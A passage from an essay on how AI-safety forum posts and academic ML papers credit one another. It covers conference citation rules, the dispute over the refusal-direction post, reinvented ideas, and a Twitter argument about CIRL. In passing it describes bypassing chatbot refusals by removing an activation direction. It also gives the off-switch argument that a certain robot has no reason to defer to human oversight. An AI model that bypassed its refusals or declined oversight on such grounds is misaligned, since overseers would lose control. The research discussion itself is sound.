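### Leaving out a post one has read

The remaining causes apply to authors who know the post. Most machine learning authors build their reference lists with BibTeX, a format in which each source is a short block of labelled text. Academic sites provide these blocks ready to copy. According to ICLR's guidelines for its 2027 conference, OpenReview, the website where ICLR handles its submissions, provides them even for papers still under review, with the authors' names left out.

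The forums didn't do this when Lang asked for it in 2023. Someone has since repeated the request, arguing that the inconvenience partly explains why policy reports ignore research on the forums. A person with authority over the site's code replied that he would accept the feature if somebody else wrote it. It is unclear whether anybody has written it. A developer had earlier mostly built a way to export posts as academic-looking PDFs, but hit an obstacle and shelved the work.

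The missing button is a weak reason to omit a source, because anyone can type the block by hand in a minute or two. It more plausibly causes bad references, like the Harvard group's. An author who leaves out a post for this reason does so deliberately, though more likely out of laziness than to take credit.

A stronger motive is the fear that referees will think less of a paper that cites forum posts. When Brauner urged people to use arXiv, he wrote that citing a preprint in a machine learning conference paper is more credible than citing a forum post. The student in *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source* complained that treating LessWrong as just another website was "snobbish".

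ICLR gives authors some grounds for the fear. Its 2026 reviewer guide reprints two reviews from past conferences as examples of good practice. One recommends rejection partly because the submission relied on a workshop paper whose full version ICLR had turned down, which the reviewer called "not work to build upon". But the submission used that paper as evidence that a problem existed. A paper that credits a post for an idea and then tests the idea doesn't depend on the post being correct.

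Papers with forum citations also get accepted, as the ICML paper on goal misgeneralization was, though it would be hard to trace submissions that referees marked down for citing a forum. Justified or not, the fear of being marked down can only affect authors who know the post, so it makes deliberate omission more likely. The same is true of the belief, which worried Brauner, that forum posts don't count.

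### What conferences require

Conference rules could discourage deliberate omission of citations, but the two main examples, the NeurIPS (2026) rules and the 2026 ICLR reviewer guide, don't make clear whether they cover forum posts. The two differ most on preprints.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICLR 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which work is concurrent | Papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 | Papers published at a peer-reviewed venue on or after 24 July 2025, two months before the deadline |
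| Papers only on arXiv | Treated like published papers | No duty to compare with them |
| Concurrent work | Authors should still cite and discuss it, and compare results where feasible | Authors need not compare, but ICLR strongly encourages them to cite what they know |
| Earlier work that influenced the submission | Authors must cite it, whatever its date | No separate rule in the answer on recent work |
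| Blog and forum posts | No mention | No mention |

Under ICLR's rules, authors may be excused for not knowing about work that has not been peer-reviewed, however old that work is, and reviewers may not reject a submission for lacking a comparison with it. The rules cover arXiv preprints, so they should cover forum posts too. Both of Geva's papers predate these rules, but under them a referee could not have rejected either paper for leaving out the logit lens post, even though the second appeared 19 months after the post. The rules protect an honest author who never saw a post, but they also remove much of the reason to look for one.

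NeurIPS is stricter with authors who did see the source. A paper that influenced a submission counts as prior work even if it appeared the week before, and a submission that closely resembles concurrent work gets extra scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit. But the rule refers to papers. The same handbook lets authors post preprints on personal websites and social media, so NeurIPS doesn't seem to define a paper by where it is posted. Under that reading, a post with experiments, code and a list of earlier work, like Turner's, might count as a paper, while a short conceptual note like Mikulik's might not.

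The area chair, the senior referee who handles a submission, settles questions such as when a work was published. Because submissions are anonymous, the referees and anyone they ask cannot check whether the authors had commented under a forum post.

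## Do forum authors credit academic work any better?

Nobody referees a forum post, so its author usually hears about missing sources from readers, after publication.

### The refusal post

In late April 2024 Andy Arditi and others, working with Neel Nanda, reported on LessWrong that a single direction in a chatbot's activations largely determines whether the chatbot refuses a harmful request. The post included a section headed "Citing this work".

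Dan Hendrycks commented on the post with a complaint from Andy Zou. Both had co-written *Representation Engineering*, an October 2023 paper on directions in a model's activations, which the post didn't mention. Zou wrote that one section of the paper "shows exactly this" and that the paper's public code included a demonstration of getting past a model's refusals.

The post's authors replied that Zou's paper had inspired them and that they had read the section carefully before writing, but had concluded that it reported something else. They took it to be about how one model recognises harmful requests and how to make it refuse them more reliably. Their own main result was a consistent way to bypass refusal while keeping the model's writing coherent. They hadn't known about the demonstration, which covered one prompt on one model.

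Hendrycks and Zou answered that making a model refuse more and making it refuse less both support the post's main claim. In a comment that Hendrycks lightly edited and posted for him, Zou wrote that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though he acknowledged that blog posts have weaker norms. They also said that the project's supervisor had discussed the paper with Hendrycks months earlier, and that the lead author had discussed it with Zou.

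Readers quickly voted the comment down to −18, which Hendrycks and Zou called dogpiling. One commenter, who claimed that their own Alignment Forum post was the earliest published work on using this kind of method against refusals, listed six ways the new post went beyond both that work and Zou's. Hendrycks disputed all six. The commenter then reread Zou's paper and still couldn't find one thing that Hendrycks said it contained. Another reader, who knew the post's authors, thought each side was wrongly assuming bad faith. This reader thought that the post had originally given poor credit and that Hendrycks and Zou had improved it, but that the talk of plagiarism was wrong because trying a new experimental setup on larger models is original work.

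On 29 April the authors apologised for the omission, added a related-work section that cites Zou's paper, and removed the "Citing this work" section to make clear that the post was an informal write-up. They still rejected the charge of duplication. A day later they pointed out that Hendrycks had added "This should be cited" to his first comment after they had replied to it, which is why their reply defended their originality and didn't address a request for a citation.

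Nanda agreed on X that Zou's paper was highly relevant and said he would cite it. Hendrycks said this would settle the matter if the coverage was fair. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, came out in June 2024 and cites Zou's.

The evidence that the writers knew the missing source is stronger here than in most cases where a paper leaves out a forum post. Geva's team may never have seen the logit lens post, but Arditi's team said they had read Zou's paper and drawn on it. Until they added the citation, which is easy to do in a post, the post fitted the definition of uncredited borrowing, at least for its general approach. The omission was more likely careless than an attempt to hide the source, since the paper was well known, Zou's team read the forum, and Arditi's team had already planned a related-work section for their own paper.

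### Does a draft have to cite anything?

Hendrycks argued that, in general, authors shouldn't expect others to cite a post that doesn't itself cover related work. Otherwise, he thought, there would be a race to the bottom in which it makes sense to publish daily research notes to claim each idea. If a note counted for as much as a finished paper, a group that posted one every evening would get credit for most of the ideas while another group spent three months on experiments and a literature search.

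He wrote that he thinks of LessWrong as a place for rough drafts, where errors will happen, and that on this view the omission was no big deal. It would be a bigger deal if people saw the post as an academic work that others had to cite.

The commenter who had written the earlier post replied that people should be free to post research updates without a thorough literature review. Many papers and posts on steering, including some on refusal, had come out around the same time.

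Hendrycks was right about the "Citing this work" section, because authors who ask for citations are asking for their post to be treated as a publication. But there is little sign yet of the race he feared. Later papers tend to cite the preprint once there is one, as *AxBench* does for Turner's steering method, so a quick forum note earns its author less credit than Hendrycks supposed.

His rule also goes wrong if people use it to decide whom later authors should credit. An author who takes an idea from a post should credit the post, however poor its own references are. nostalgebraist missed the earlier paper by Kao and colleagues, but someone who learned the logit lens from his post should still cite both the post and the paper. Leaving out the post as a penalty would only make the idea's history harder to trace.

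The drafts defence is reasonable for sources an author hasn't found. A proper search takes time, as Rice and Manheim found when they turned a post into a preprint. But naming a paper one has already read and used takes a minute. Hendrycks considered the earlier work that Arditi's team did cite less related than Zou's, and he thought this selection made the post look like a bigger advance than it was. A partial list can mislead readers more than no list, because they assume it includes the most closely related work.

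Forum authors who excuse missing references by calling their posts drafts also weaken their own complaints about not being cited, because an academic can fairly reply that such an informal post doesn't need citing either. A workable standard for both sides would be to cite any work they know they used, and to search more thoroughly when they claim to be first. The NeurIPS rule on work that influenced a submission already covers the first part.

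### Reinventing ideas at home

In a 2023 thread, LessWrong users listed ideas that the site had reinvented. One user listed logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published in 2016. The user had heard that many of its ideas were in *Probability and Finance*, a 2001 book by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, but hadn't read the book.

Shafer and Vovk build probability theory out of betting games. They define the probability of an event as, roughly, the smallest stake that a gambler who can't go into debt could reliably turn into 1 if the event happens. For example, a gambler betting at even odds on two tosses of a fair coin can start with 0.25, bet it all on heads, and have 0.5 after the first head. Betting it all on heads again gives 1 after the second. No smaller stake is enough, so the probability of two heads is 0.25.

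Logical induction also uses bets, but on mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the statement is true. The prices must not allow any trader with limited computing time to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose each contract is a bet that a different far-off digit of π is 7, and each costs 0.5. About one in ten should pay out, so a trader who sells them all gains 0.4 per contract on average, and the profits grow without limit. The prices must therefore fall towards 0.1.

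The two theories share a way of thinking about probability but apply it to different problems. Both also draw on the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who was defining probabilities through bets in the 1930s. A secondhand remark from someone who hadn't read the book doesn't show that Garrabrant's group repeated the book's results.

Another contributor gave the example of comparative advantage, the principle that people gain from trade when each specialises in what they give up least to produce, even if one of them is better at everything. The contributor complained that Yudkowsky's essay on the point of trade lists many sources of this advantage without naming the concept, and is rude about economics textbooks that explain it well. Another user was willing to bet at good odds that Yudkowsky knew the concept. If so, he didn't reinvent it, but the essay wouldn't show a reader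 who had never taken economics where to learn more.

A similar thread on the EA Forum provides a clearer example. Yudkowsky gave the name "conservation of expected evidence" to the rule that a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing the evidence:

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*)

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a patient has an illness and a 30 percent chance that a test will come back positive. If a positive result would raise the chance of illness to 60 percent, a negative one must lower it to about 3 percent, because 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.03 ≈ 0.2.

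A contributor pointed out that this is a case of the law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability theory, and that neither Yudkowsky's essay nor the comments under it mention the law. Another participant thought the new name was at worst "rebranding the wheel", and was sure that people on LessWrong hadn't derived the theorem independently. The new name still affects credit, since Belrose and colleagues cited Yudkowsky's 2007 blog essay for this textbook result in their machine learning paper on the tuned lens.

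Several people in the 2023 thread defended reinvention. One argued that researchers have to divide their time between reading earlier thinkers and working things out for themselves, and that it would be "nuts" to finish all the reading first. He often assumes he is reinventing something and doesn't think it worth his time to check. If a reader names the earlier work in the comments, he is grateful and doesn't think anything has gone wrong. Another user thought forum writers should be more scholarly and humble, but that mistakes about origins matter only when people do research or explain the field to outsiders.

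This is a sensible way to learn, but it gives credit only if someone spots the earlier work and later authors read the comments. Although a commenter named Kao's paper under the logit lens post, later accounts still start with the post. The defence applies equally to a professor who never reads LessWrong and reinvents an idea posted there. It doesn't cover Arditi's post, because Arditi and his co-authors had read the paper they left out.

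### Hadfield-Menell and Habryka

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI safety researcher at MIT, and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong argued for several days on Twitter about how the forum treats academics. The exchange probably took place in 2025, because one participant said GPT-4, released in March 2023, had come out about two years earlier. Most of it concerned cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley proposed in 2016.

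In CIRL, a person and a robot play a game in which they earn the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The robot doesn't know at the start what the person wants, so it does well by learning from what the person does.

A related paper by the same team applies this uncertainty to an off-switch. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person. It can act, switch itself off, or let the person decide. If the person judges *U* correctly and allows only actions with a positive value, letting them decide is never worse on average:

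average of max(*U*, 0) ≥ max(average of *U*, 0)

Suppose the robot gives the action an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, switching off is worth 0, and letting the person decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, acting and letting the person decide are both worth 10, so it gains nothing from human oversight. Forum writers objected on these grounds that a robot that has learned all it can about human wishes has no reason to defer to anyone.

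Hadfield-Menell said he knew this and had never claimed otherwise. He meant CIRL as a precise language for analysing alignment problems. He said that for about ten years, people from the LessWrong community had come to his lab and to conferences to convince him that it wasn't a solution. He thought the forum kept out people with different intellectual commitments. His first example was an economist who posted a paper on LessWrong and got only attacks on its assumptions in response, but he wouldn't identify the economist.

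Habryka doubted that story without a link to the discussion. He replied that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on CIRL, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it. He said critics were answering Russell, who had a far larger audience and had presented the idea as much closer to a solution. He also found no sign that Hadfield-Menell had tried to correct the misunderstanding on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell answered that he had stayed away because of how people there treated outsiders, and that critics should judge an idea by the paper that sets it out. Habryka said he would judge it by everything an author and their co-authors had said about it.

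Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student in Russell's research centre, partly agreed with both men. He thought that the forum had discussed CIRL a lot but not very charitably, and guessed that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper. But he said that referees at machine learning conferences made the same mistake, and that some follow-up work from the centre itself read more like algorithms than analysis. This undermines Hadfield-Menell's claim that academics had little trouble understanding the idea. Habryka later conceded in a long summary that what Hadfield-Menell had wanted from the paper had received little engagement, and called this sad. Hadfield-Menell said that he wouldn't read the summary because it opened by disputing his account of academic norms.

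Almost all of this concerns how forum authors engage with academic work rather than whether they credit it. Nobody on the forum claimed credit for inventing CIRL or omitted Hadfield-Menell's team from its history. Hadfield-Menell complained that people discussing the idea had attributed claims to it that he never made.

Hadfield-Menell's most specific example does concern credit. He said that Ryan Carey, in a 2018 workshop paper, cited a 2017 paper that Hadfield-Menell had written with Smitha Milli, then described his own work as dropping an assumption in order to study robots with a wrong model of what people want. Hadfield-Menell said the 2017 paper had already studied such robots. If he is right, Carey cited the paper without crediting part of its contents, which a check of the reference list would miss. Russell's public statements can't explain the mistake either, because Carey was describing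 a particular paper.

Hadfield-Menell listed standards for related work among the academic habits that LessWrong undervalues. Arun Jose, another participant, replied that he more often saw academics enter alignment research without the most basic literature review, especially in the last couple of years. Hadfield-Menell agreed that many newcomers weren't doing their homework. He also said the forum's reaction affects how much he cites LessWrong and whether he recommends it to his students. So an unpleasant reception can reduce citations even from academics who know the forum well, because they and their students may stop reading it.
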